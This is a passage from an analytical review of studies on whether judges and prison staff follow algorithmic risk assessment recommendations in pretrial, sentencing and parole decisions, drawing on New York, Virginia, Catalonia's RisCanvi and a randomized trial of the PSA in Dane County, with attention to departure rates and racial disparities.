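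Judges in New Jersey seem to depart less. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo 2021) draws on observations of 372 randomly chosen hearings on supervised release in two of the state's courts after the 2017 reform. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended level of monitoring in 16 percent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests by increasing supervision. New Jersey requires written reasons for a departure, which may have helped keep the number down. But because the sample included only hearings on supervised release, it is weak evidence about contested detention hearings, where both sides have more reason to dispute the recommendation.

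The observers also recorded whether judges followed the steps of the new procedure, such as telling defendants their risk scores and the conditions of monitoring. In 39 percent of cases, they saw at least one sign of a reduced review. Rengifo calls these lapses departures too, although they are departures from the procedure rather than the recommendation. They may matter more than the 16 percent for assessing whether judges simply ratify recommendations, because a judge who accepts the recommended level without explaining it to the defendant may not have read it.

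After a large county in the southeastern United States introduced a new pretrial tool, the length of detention and the use of release without money changed little. Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, attribute this largely to judges, who frequently departed from the recommendation and chose harsher terms, often with a financial condition. By contrast, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

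The most recent sentencing figures come from Virginia. For the year to June 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reported that judges concurred with the guidelines in 88.4 percent of the 4,225 cases eligible for the nonviolent offender tool. But the Commission counts a judge as concurring even if the judge rejects a recommended alternative and imposes the usual jail or prison term, so a judge who rejected every such recommendation could still have a concurrence rate of 100 percent.

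Of the people recommended for an alternative to prison, 49.3 percent received one. About a third of these alternatives included a jail term of less than a year, so the share who avoided incarceration altogether was lower.

| Source | Court and cases | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | New York City, 251,917 arraignments, 2021–2023; city's Release Assessment | Judge grants ROR when the tool recommends it | 30% of violent felonies, 51% of nonviolent felonies, 83% of misdemeanors |
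| Goh and colleagues | Same | Judge withholds ROR when the tool recommends against it | 96% of violent felonies, 89% of nonviolent felonies, 75% of misdemeanors |
| Anwar and colleagues | Individual US judges; advisory pretrial tool | Judge follows a recommendation to release | Under 40% of the time for 15% of judges; over 70% for 22% |
| Rengifo | Two New Jersey courts, 372 hearings after the 2017 reform; state pretrial tool | Prosecutor asks to depart from the recommended monitoring | 16% of hearings; judges granted most requests |
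| Copp and colleagues | Large southeastern county; pretrial tool | Judge departs from the recommendation | Frequent, and towards harsher terms |
| Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission | Virginia, 4,225 eligible offenders, July 2024–June 2025; nonviolent offender tool | Judge orders an alternative when the tool recommends it | 49.3% |

### Mostly towards severity

When American judges depart from a risk tool's recommendation, they usually choose something harsher. The pattern is clearest in New York's felony cases. For violent felonies, judges rejected 70 percent of the recommendations for release on recognizance but only 4 percent of the recommendations against it. For nonviolent felonies, the figures were 49 and 11 percent.

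The pattern doesn't hold for misdemeanors, where judges rejected 17 percent of recommendations for ROR and 25 percent of recommendations against it. Harsher departures were still far more common, because the tool recommended ROR for 92 percent of misdemeanor defendants. Out of 1,000 defendants, about 156 would have got stricter terms than recommended (17 percent of 920), and at most 20 would have got ROR against the tool's recommendation (25 percent of no more than 80).

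The direction of departures depends partly on what the tool recommends. If it recommends the mildest option for nearly everyone, nearly every departure has to be harsher, even if the judge is fairly lenient. A tool with a stricter cut-off would make the same judge look lenient. Determining whether judges lean towards severity therefore requires a separate rejection rate for each type of recommendation.

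In Virginia, too, most departures were toward harsher sentences. The nonviolent offender tool recommended an alternative sentence for roughly 2,070 people in the year to June 2025, and about 1,050 of them didn't get one. Only about 280 of all the eligible offenders received a sentence that the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted as more lenient than the guidelines and the tool allowed.

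But in the same year, Virginia's judges usually declined to impose the longer sentences that the state's risk tool for sex offenders allowed. The tool raised the top of the recommended range for 133 people convicted of rape or sexual assault. Judges sentenced 115 of them, or 86 percent, within or below the ordinary range. Eight got sentences in the added part of the range, and ten got sentences above the extended range.

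These judges weren't departing from a recommendation, since raising the top of a range allows a harsher sentence without recommending one. Still, both sets of figures suggest that judges are attached to the usual sentence. They keep to it about half the time when one tool recommends a milder sentence, and most of the time when the other allows a harsher one.

That attachment also helps to explain why judges agree so often with Virginia's guidelines as a whole. In 17,867 felony cases, judges followed the guidelines 81.4 percent of the time, sentenced below them 9.6 percent of the time, and sentenced above them 9 percent of the time. For nonviolent offenders without a violent record, the Commission based the guidelines on the time that similar people had served before the state abolished parole. It also keeps the ranges broad and revises the guidelines in light of judges' departures. The high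 agreement rate may therefore reflect how closely the guidelines match what judges already do. Judges are much less likely to follow Virginia's recommendations for alternatives to jail, which were meant to change their sentencing.

### Departures that begin with a lawyer

A judge who departs from the tool's recommendation may only be following a pretrial officer's suggestion or, as in the New Jersey hearings, granting a prosecutor's request. A judge who followed the tool unless the prosecutor objected, and then did what the prosecutor recommended, would depart from the tool fairly often without deciding anything independently.

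Plea bargaining creates the same difficulty at sentencing. About 90 percent of Virginia's guidelines cases ended in a guilty plea. Judges' most common explanation for sentencing below the guidelines, and also for sentencing above them, was that they had accepted a plea agreement. In such cases the lawyers have usually negotiated all or part of the sentence, and the judge may only have approved it. The judge could still have refused the agreement, just as a judge can refuse a risk tool's recommendation.

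Older research suggests that prosecutors have considerable influence on bail decisions in New York. Goh and colleagues note that differences between the boroughs may partly reflect the policies of their five district attorneys, which the study could not separate from the judges' own views. New York's low rates of following the tool's recommendations show that judges weren't merely approving them, but they are weaker evidence of independent judgment, because some judges may have been deferring to the prosecutor.

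### Differences between judges and boroughs

An average follow rate of 60 percent could mean that every judge in a court follows six recommendations in ten, or that half the judges follow nearly all of them and the other half follow few. The difference matters to defendants. It also matters when assessing whether judges merely ratify recommendations, because a moderate average can hide some judges who follow every recommendation.

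Anwar and colleagues found that the area a judge represented, the judge's previous occupation and the judge's age all helped predict how often the judge followed recommendations, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judge. Judges who followed recommendations often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did.

How often a judge follows recommendations to release defendants doesn't show whether the judge trusts the tool. A judge who releases nearly everyone will follow nearly all of these recommendations, even without reading them. Ranking judges by how often they follow them would therefore give much the same order as ranking them by leniency. Distinguishing trust from leniency requires looking at what the same judges do when the tool recommends against release.

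New York's boroughs provide that test. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of recommendations for ROR, compared with 58 percent in Brooklyn and 39 to 43 percent in the other three boroughs. On these figures alone, they look like the tool's most faithful users. But they were also the likeliest to grant ROR when the tool recommended against it, in 33 percent of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 3 to 9 percent elsewhere. Bronx judges were simply more willing to release people. (The pattern disappears for violent felonies, where they followed only 27 percent of recommendations for ROR.)

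Differences among defendants explain some of the gap between boroughs. People charged in Manhattan had more prior convictions, pending cases and warrants than people charged elsewhere. After adjusting for such differences across all charges, Goh and colleagues found that Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a recommendation of ROR, and Brooklyn judges nine points more likely. Concurrence in felony cases also varies among Virginia's circuits, from 63.3 percent in Arlington to 89.7 percent around Radford, although the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission notes that some places have more alternatives to prison than others.

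Differences this large are strong evidence against the claim that risk tools have generally taken over the decision. If they had, defendants with the same recommendation would get much the same result from any judge. But inconsistency does little to justify judicial discretion. A defendant in the Bronx and another in Queens with the same score and the same kind of charge may leave court on quite different terms, and neither could learn why from the risk report.

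Anwar and colleagues also found that defendants assigned to judges who followed recommendations more often were no more likely to reoffend than those assigned to judges who followed them less often, even though far more of them were released. The comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, not just those released, so it counts any additional reoffending that resulted from the extra releases. It assumes that the two groups of judges had similar defendants, which may not hold when judges represent different areas.

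### Departures and race

New York's tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for nearly equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants charged with violent felonies (78, 78 and 77 percent). Judges followed those recommendations much less equally, granting ROR to 26 percent of the Black defendants recommended for it, 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of the white defendants. They set bail for 44, 39 and 29 percent of these groups, respectively.

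After Goh and colleagues adjusted for borough, year, charge, criminal history, housing and other characteristics, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to nine, and the gap in bail fell from 15 points to six. They argue that the part of the gap explained by these characteristics is also a problem, because the tool had already counted past warrants, convictions and unstable housing before it recommended ROR. They think judges gave these facts too much weight, which harmed Black defendants more.

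This argument is plausible but incomplete. Everyone with a score from 19 to 25 gets the same recommendation, although people with lower scores miss court more often. A judge who releases fewer people with a past warrant may be counting the warrant twice, or may be noticing a difference in risk that the recommendation doesn't reflect. The adjustment accounted for criminal history but not the score, so it shows that judges gave weight to a warrant, but not that they gave it too much. The 39 percent rate for violent felony defendants with a perfect score is stronger evidence, because 96 percent of people with that score attend every court date.

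The remaining nine points are also an imprecise measure of racial bias. The city's data put robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping into a single category, so judges may have been reacting to differences between charges that the researchers could not see. Goh and colleagues say the results don't necessarily indicate overt bias.

Other studies also link departures to racial disparities. In the southeastern county, Copp and colleagues found that harsher departures particularly affected Black and Latino defendants. Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed recommendations more often. In New Jersey, Rengifo found that most Latino defendants were more likely to get a reduced review. This is a different kind of disadvantage, because the judge may have paid less attention to their cases, whatever the outcome.

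Whether judges would reduce disparities by following a risk tool may depend on the tool. New York's predicts only whether people will come back to court, and it recommends release on recognizance at similar rates for each group. Tools that predict new arrests tend to give Black defendants higher scores, as COMPAS did in Broward County. A judge who followed such a tool more closely could reproduce that difference in decisions.

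### Catalonia, where staff rarely change the result

The lowest departure rate comes from prisons rather than courtrooms. Catalonia, which runs its own prisons within Spain, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, break the terms of a temporary release, or harm themselves or others in custody. The results inform decisions about temporary leave, transfers and parole. Jordi Camps, who was in charge of the prison system's rehabilitation services, estimated that staff reached the same result as the algorithm in at least 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. In *RisCanvi*, an El País article (Pascual, 2021), Camps put the share of results that staff change at 1 percent.

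These estimates come from one official and concern the risk level, not the parole decision. Several hundred psychologists, lawyers, social workers and other staff enter information about prisoners, and about a hundred of them, called validators, confirm or change the level. Treatment teams then make proposals to prison boards, which decide under the supervision of the prison administration and specialist judges (Pedrosa, 2025). A judge approves or refuses parole requests after reading a report from the prison, part of which comes from RisCanvi. There is no comparable estimate of how often these judges reject the prison's proposals.

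RisCanvi doesn't recommend keeping anyone in prison. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that a high score may lead to a shorter leave or an electronic tag instead of a refusal. Staff who think a high-risk prisoner should be let out can therefore keep the risk level unchanged and argue for release with precautions. That would be a departure in an American court, but it doesn't count as one with RisCanvi.

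Some of the agreement must be coincidence, as in the example of the judge who never looks. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit covering 220,672 evaluations from 2010 to 2021, found that most evaluations produced a low risk level for every outcome. If the staff also think most prisoners are low-risk, their judgments will often match the tool's. The staff also supply the tool's answers, and some of these call for judgment, such as how impulsive a prisoner is. A psychologist who disagrees with a result can reconsider an answer instead of overriding the level, much as some Virginia pretrial officers described doing.

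Even so, officials and the tool are unlikely to agree 95 or 99 percent of the time by coincidence, and there is some evidence that officials defer to it. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi for years, reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would rate more prisoners as dangerous on their own, yet change at most one result in twenty, some of them must be accepting risk levels they would not have chosen. In that case deference helps prisoners, whereas critics of risk tools usually worry that it harms them. The inference isn't certain, because officials may judge differently in a research exercise than in a case they are responsible for.

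RisCanvi is inaccurate enough that one would expect its users to have errors to correct. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019. About 29 percent returned to prison for a new crime within five years, and RisCanvi had failed to flag 84 percent of them, or roughly 24 percent of everyone released. If staff changed at most 5 percent of the risk levels, they left most of these misses uncorrected even if every change was right. They may not have been able to spot the misses, since reoffending is hard to predict for people as well as for formulas.

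Gemma Galdón, whose firm was preparing to audit RisCanvi in 2021, told Pascual that the lack of clear instructions was a very serious problem. She argued that if the decision is left to the user, some people will always trust the software more and approve what it produces. *El Estado algorítmico*, a 2026 article, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It relies on laws, technical assessments and official documents, which can show that a procedure makes it easy to approve the software's output but not how often people do so.

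By the time a parole request reaches a judge, prison staff have adopted the algorithm's risk level as their own. A judge who accepts it may be deferring to professionals who know the prisoner, without realizing how rarely those professionals disagree with the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker, which makes it very difficult for a prisoner to appeal the score.

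## Whether seeing a score changes what judges decide

A judge who releases a defendant the tool rates low-risk might have done so anyway. To learn whether the score mattered, researchers have to estimate what judges would have decided without it, because they can't observe the same judge deciding the same case both ways. They therefore look for two groups of defendants who are alike in everything except what the judge saw.

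Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool rarely isolates the tool's effect, because courts usually make other changes at the same time. Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA in 2017. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that around the same time the county shortened the wait between arrest and the first hearing, made text reminders of court dates more widely available, and issued more citations in place of arrests. Any of these changes could have affected who came before the court or how many people missed a hearing. Two studies avoid this problem, one by using the cut-off in Virginia's sentencing tool and the other by running a randomized trial in Dane County.

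### A jump at Virginia's cut-off

Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders recommends an alternative to jail or prison for people whose scores are low enough. Sentences tend to rise with the score, because people with higher scores usually have longer records. If judges ignored the recommendation, a graph of sentences against scores should climb through the cut-off without a break. Stevenson and Doleac looked for a break with a method called regression discontinuity, which fits a separate line to the cases on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. In simplified form, they estimated:

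sentence = a + b × score + c × above + d × (score × above) + other facts about the case

Here "above" is 1 for offenders who scored too high for a recommendation and 0 for everyone else. The numbers b and d let the two lines have different slopes, and c is the size of the jump.

The method is unreliable if the people who fill in the worksheets adjust scores to move offenders across the cut-off, as one of Virginia's pretrial officers described doing with the state's bail tool. Offenders just inside the cut-off would then be those whom officials favored, and they might have received lighter sentences anyway. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cut-off in age, gender, race, recent convictions, type of offense or the sentence that the guidelines recommended. This is reassuring, but they could not use the usual check for a pile-up of scores on the favorable side, because the tool's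 whole-number weights, many of them multiples of three, make scores bunch at certain values throughout the range.

In the 2019 working paper, offenders just inside the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore kept about one person in 17 near the cut-off from being locked up. The *Online Appendix* to the published article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) has similar but rather imprecise estimates. The gap of 1.75 months in average sentences has a standard error of 0.81 months, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from five days to more than three months.

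A tool that affected only borderline cases would be of little use, since most of the benefit should come from people whose risk is clearly low or clearly high. Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences followed estimated risk about a quarter more closely once judges had the tool. They estimated scores from each offender's age, offense and record because the state had none for people sentenced before the tool existed. In the working paper, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of offenders with the highest estimated scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest.

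Judges may not be solely responsible for this. Lawyers could see the completed worksheet during plea negotiations, and prosecutors may have offered better deals to offenders whose box was ticked. Worksheets were also missing for about 30 percent of the offenders who seemed eligible. Some were probably ineligible for reasons the data didn't show, but staff at the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission said that officials were less likely to complete the form when the lawyers had already agreed on a sentence.

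Judges rejected most of the tool's recommendations for diversion. They diverted 44 percent of the people it recommended and 16 percent of the others. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article about immigration detention that cites the Virginia study, reports different figures, with judges overriding 57 percent of recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of those against it.

### Why incarceration did not fall

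The tool kept some low-risk people out of jail and prison, but it did not reduce the total number of nonviolent offenders incarcerated. To measure the total effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for ineligible ones over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. It assumes that sentences for the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had in the years before it was introduced.

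In the updated estimates, the tool raised the incarceration rate among eligible offenders by one percentage point (standard error 0.9) and lengthened the average sentence by 0.2 months (standard error 0.2). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The tool can change who is diverted from jail without changing the total, because judges seem to have read an empty checkbox as a warning. Suppose that 50 of 100 offenders qualify for a recommendation, marked by a tick on the form. Without the tool, a judge diverts 20 of those 50 and 12 of the other 50. With the tool, the judge diverts 22 and 10. Two more people with a tick avoid jail and two more without one go to jail, so the total diverted stays at 32. The policy contained no instruction to treat the second group more harshly, but judges who had learned that a tick meant low risk could easily conclude that no tick meant high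 risk.

Virginia's sex offender tool can only lengthen the recommended range, yet Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences fell for rape, though they rose sharply for sexual assault. In the working paper, the average rape sentence fell by about 24 percent. People convicted of rape who scored above the first cut-off got longer sentences than those just below it, but leniency towards those with low scores more than offset this. Several judges told the researchers they were more comfortable being lenient when they could point to a low score as a second opinion.

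If the tool had helped judges choose better whom to lock up, reoffending should have fallen even with the same number of people incarcerated. Instead, the updated estimates show a rise of 0.8 percentage points in new felony convictions within three years, with a standard error of 0.5. This may be partly because the tool predicted poorly. Its AUC was only 0.58, and the machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built as a benchmark reached just 0.59. They note that the offenders had all committed fairly similar crimes, which makes them hard to rank by risk.

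The tool's influence also seems to have faded. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell gradually from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Training and novelty may have led judges to rely on the tool more at first, or judges may have tried it and learned little from it.

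The falling diversion rate is weaker evidence than the shrinking jump that the score's effect faded, because the low-risk group had grown from a quarter of eligible offenders to 46 percent by 2016, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Judges who accepted recommendations for the lowest-risk quarter might reasonably have rejected some for the rest of the larger group. The diversion rate was also back at 49 percent in the year to June 2025.

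### Age, race and full compliance

Much of the gap between the tool's advice and the judges' decisions involved young offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. After courts began using the tool, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent.

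Those effects would have been much larger if judges had followed the tool's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance by replacing actual sentences with those the tool implied. In the simulation, the relative incarceration rate of young offenders rose by 15 percentage points, and their relative sentences grew by roughly half. The actual rise in their relative incarceration rate after the tool was introduced was 4 points, so judges' departures from the recommendations prevented about three-quarters of the increase.

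The effect on racial disparities is less clear. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in the racial gap in punishment, even though White offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence. They could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in the relative sentences of Black offenders. According to an abstract of the study in the AI Incident Database, sentencing in Virginia was already quite racially disparate. Judges who already treat Black defendants more harshly may not become any harsher when a tool rates those defendants as higher risk.

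They also applied the tool's advice unevenly. Black offenders received sentences about 12 percent longer than other offenders with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. And in the courts where the cut-off made the most difference, the gap between Black and white offenders did widen, by about 4 percentage points for incarceration and 17 percent for sentence length. The first of these estimates is only weakly significant, and judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but decline to generalize from it. (Early studies of pretrial tools, including Kentucky's, also found wider racial gaps, but largely because some regions used the tools more than others.)

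What full compliance would have done to incarceration overall depends on what "compliance" means, since a shorter jail term can also count as diversion for someone facing prison. The Online Appendix includes four versions:

| Sentence for low-risk offenders | Sentence for everyone else | Change in share incarcerated | Change in typical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | As the judge decided | −19 points | −40% |
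| None if facing jail, 12 months in jail if facing prison | As the judge decided | −7 points | −12% |
| None if facing jail, 12 months in jail if facing prison | Average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | +5 points | −20% |
| No jail or prison | Average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | −7 points | −51% |

The increase in the third row comes at least partly from how the simulation works. If judges release one offender and jail a similar one for a year, the average sentence is six months, and a simulation that gives both offenders six months jails one more person than the judges did. Apart from this effect, judges who strictly followed the scores would have incarcerated considerably fewer people. Stevenson and Doleac's published article therefore describes less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence and longer sentences for the young as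 a drawback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add, from the same simulations, that reoffending would have been slightly higher.

The legislature wanted fewer nonviolent offenders in prison, but its judges' decisions hindered that goal. Whether those decisions were wrong depends mostly on whether a 20-year-old should get a longer sentence than a 40-year-old for the same theft.

### A coin toss in Dane County

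The best way to find out how a score affects judges' decisions is to choose at random the cases in which they see it. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab persuaded Dane County to do this with the PSA from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect real judicial decisions.

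A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. If the last digit was even, court staff printed the defendant's PSA scores, the county's recommendation, and the age and criminal record they were based on, and gave the printout to the person deciding bail. If the digit was odd, staff provided no printout. Prosecutors did not know the number in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the decision-maker read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or past.

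Court commissioners, not full judges, handle first hearings in Dane County and made the decisions in the study. It is unclear how many took part. The county's reports refer to commissioners in the plural, while Imai and colleagues write of "the judge". The commissioners chose between cash bail and a signature bond, Wisconsin's name for release on recognizance.

The first published results cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year, counting only each person's first case. The commissioners ordered signature bonds at almost the same overall rate with and without the printout, for 705 of the 948 people with one and 705 of the 943 without.

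The result is different when each decision is compared with the recommendation for that defendant, which staff could calculate whether or not the commissioner saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that commissioners without the printout went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. With the printout, they agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0).

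Commissioners agreed with the PSA's advice in nearly 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it. Seeing it raised the rate to about 75 percent, so the printout changed the decision in perhaps one case in 18. The second figure alone could wrongly suggest that commissioners were deferring to the PSA in three cases out of four.

The changes went in both directions, so agreement with the recommendations could rise while the total number of signature bonds stayed the same. If 28 people in every 1,000 moved from cash bail to a signature bond and another 28 moved from a signature bond to cash bail, all as recommended, agreement would rise by 5.6 percentage points and the totals would not change.

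The complete trial data, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the printout had some influence, especially for people with high scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less. Greiner and colleagues had also found, in the first year, that bail varied less from case to case among defendants with a printout. This would be expected if the recommendation gave commissioners a common starting point, but it does not show that their decisions were better.

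### Errors with and without the printout

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The second mistake can't be observed, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in invisible mistakes without identifying any of them. Because the court assigned printouts at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a mistake. If the printout raises the share who correctly get a signature bond by one point, it must lower the share who wrongly get cash bail by one point. The total change is therefore:

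change in errors = change in (signature bond and arrested) − w × change in (signature bond and not arrested)

The weight w is how bad an unnecessary demand for cash bail is compared with releasing someone who is arrested again. If the two are equally bad, w is 1. The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works:

| Decision and result | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
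| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Releases that led to an arrest fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. Together, these changes reduced the error rate by 1.7 points (after rounding), which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants separately.

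This is weaker evidence that the printout was useless than it may seem. A rough calculation from the counts above gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, while the printout changed the agreement rate by only 5.6 points. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the improvement might not have shown up clearly in 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect. That is a fair description for effects on decisions, but it overstates the trial's ability to detect effects on errors.

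The complete data support the same conclusion, however. Danser and colleagues found that police arrested 28 percent of the defendants with a printout and 27 percent of those without one before their cases ended. They also found no significant differences in missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or racial disparities. Early data hinted that the printout made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but the numbers were small. In the first year, 84 percent of women with a printout got signature bonds, compared with 79 percent of women without one. For men, the figures were 72 and 74 percent.

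The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how well its recommendations would have performed. When the commissioner ordered a signature bond, the researchers knew whether the person was arrested again. When the commissioner demanded cash but the PSA recommended a signature bond, they considered the best and worst possible outcomes. Across that range, following the recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions. The commissioners' decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary demand for cash is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. Below that weight the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

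Much of this harshness may come from the county's own table of recommendations, so the comparison tests the local policy as much as the statistical tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the commissioners' decisions. But that model is now old, and it was given only a short list of facts about each defendant.

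### What one county can show

Dane County includes Madison, the state capital, and a large university. Its population of about 540,000 is 84 percent white and somewhat richer than average. People arrested for misdemeanors could pay a standard amount from a statewide schedule and leave before seeing a commissioner, so those who reached a hearing either faced a felony or hadn't paid. Commissioners already gave about three-quarters of defendants a signature bond, so a tool had less room to reduce cash bail than it would in a harsher court.

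The trial may also understate the printout's influence, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without it. After a few months of reading that a pending charge adds points and an old conviction adds few, they could have begun to apply the same reasoning to defendants without a printout. Decisions in the two groups would then differ less than decisions in a court that used the PSA and a court that never had. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected the next and found none, but a gradual change in the commissioners' habits across all cases would be hard to detect that way.

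Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect on arrests and missed hearings, and describe both as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail decisions hardly affect these outcomes. They estimate that about 95 percent of defendants would return to court or not, and be arrested or not, regardless of whether they got a signature bond or cash bail.

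If the second explanation is right, then even a perfect forecast could have improved outcomes for very few people, and we can infer little from the result about places where judges choose between release and detention. Jail keeps a defendant from missing court or committing a burglary, but many people in Dane County who owed $500 presumably paid it and went home. The researchers are running trials of the PSA in other jurisdictions, which should help to determine whether the tool is weak or the judges' decisions in Dane County had little effect on outcomes.

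Dane County ended randomization of the PSA without waiting for the final results. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

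### Hypothetical cases and lay volunteers

Researchers have much more control in vignette studies, where judges read a short description of an invented offender and choose a sentence. Only some judges see a risk score, and researchers can change one detail, such as the offender's income, while keeping everything else the same. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran such a study with practicing judges. Stevenson and Doleac report that, in this study, a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of poorer and richer offenders, possibly because it brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind.

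That result deserves attention because neither field study could have found it. In Virginia, the tool added points for unemployment, so a harsher sentence for an unemployed offender might reflect a higher score and not how the judge reacted to the score. (Judges there gave unemployed people slightly shorter sentences than employed people with the same score.) Researchers can hold the score constant in a vignette. But a judge reading a vignette isn't sentencing a real person, and has little besides the score to consider in one page of text. A judge in court also has a presentence report, two lawyers and a defendant, so vignettes probably exaggerate how much attention judges give to scores.

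Laboratory studies with lay people resemble court decisions less closely, since participants usually predict whether someone will reoffend rather than decide what should happen to that person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two from 2019. In the first, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In the second, by Green and Chen, people who saw the advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but much less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

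If accuracy was their only aim, these participants trusted the algorithm too little. This does not show that judges trust risk scores too little, because judges have other aims, see facts that the tool lacks, and may be using a tool as weak as Virginia's. Still, the laboratory results make it less likely that people generally tend to do what a computer recommends.

### Twenty-two studies with a warning attached

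The most favorable evidence for risk tools comes from a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when officials began to use risk assessments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the pooled odds ratios were 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, both statistically significant.

The first of these reductions is not small, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both that way. If a court incarcerated 50 people in 100, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 39. If 30 people in 100 reoffended, a ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27. A tool that reliably reduced both incarceration and reoffending would be a remarkable success.

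Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies they reviewed had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many reforms that bring in a tool are meant to reduce incarceration, so the change measured in a before-and-after study will tend to include the effects of the new policy, extra funding and retrained staff as well as those of the tool. Pooling 22 such studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error they share. Virginia also adopted its tool to reduce incarceration, but Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction when they compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones.

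Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they noted the same shortage of good studies. One randomized trial and one careful study of a cut-off should count for more than a couple of dozen weaker comparisons, even though the two stronger studies cover only two places.

### Automation bias

Legal scholars often worry that judges will develop automation bias and accept a tool's output uncritically. A judge with four minutes per hearing, an official-looking number and no time to read the file would seem especially prone to this. If automation bias were common, decisions should follow recommendations almost everywhere, and more closely as judges got used to the tool.

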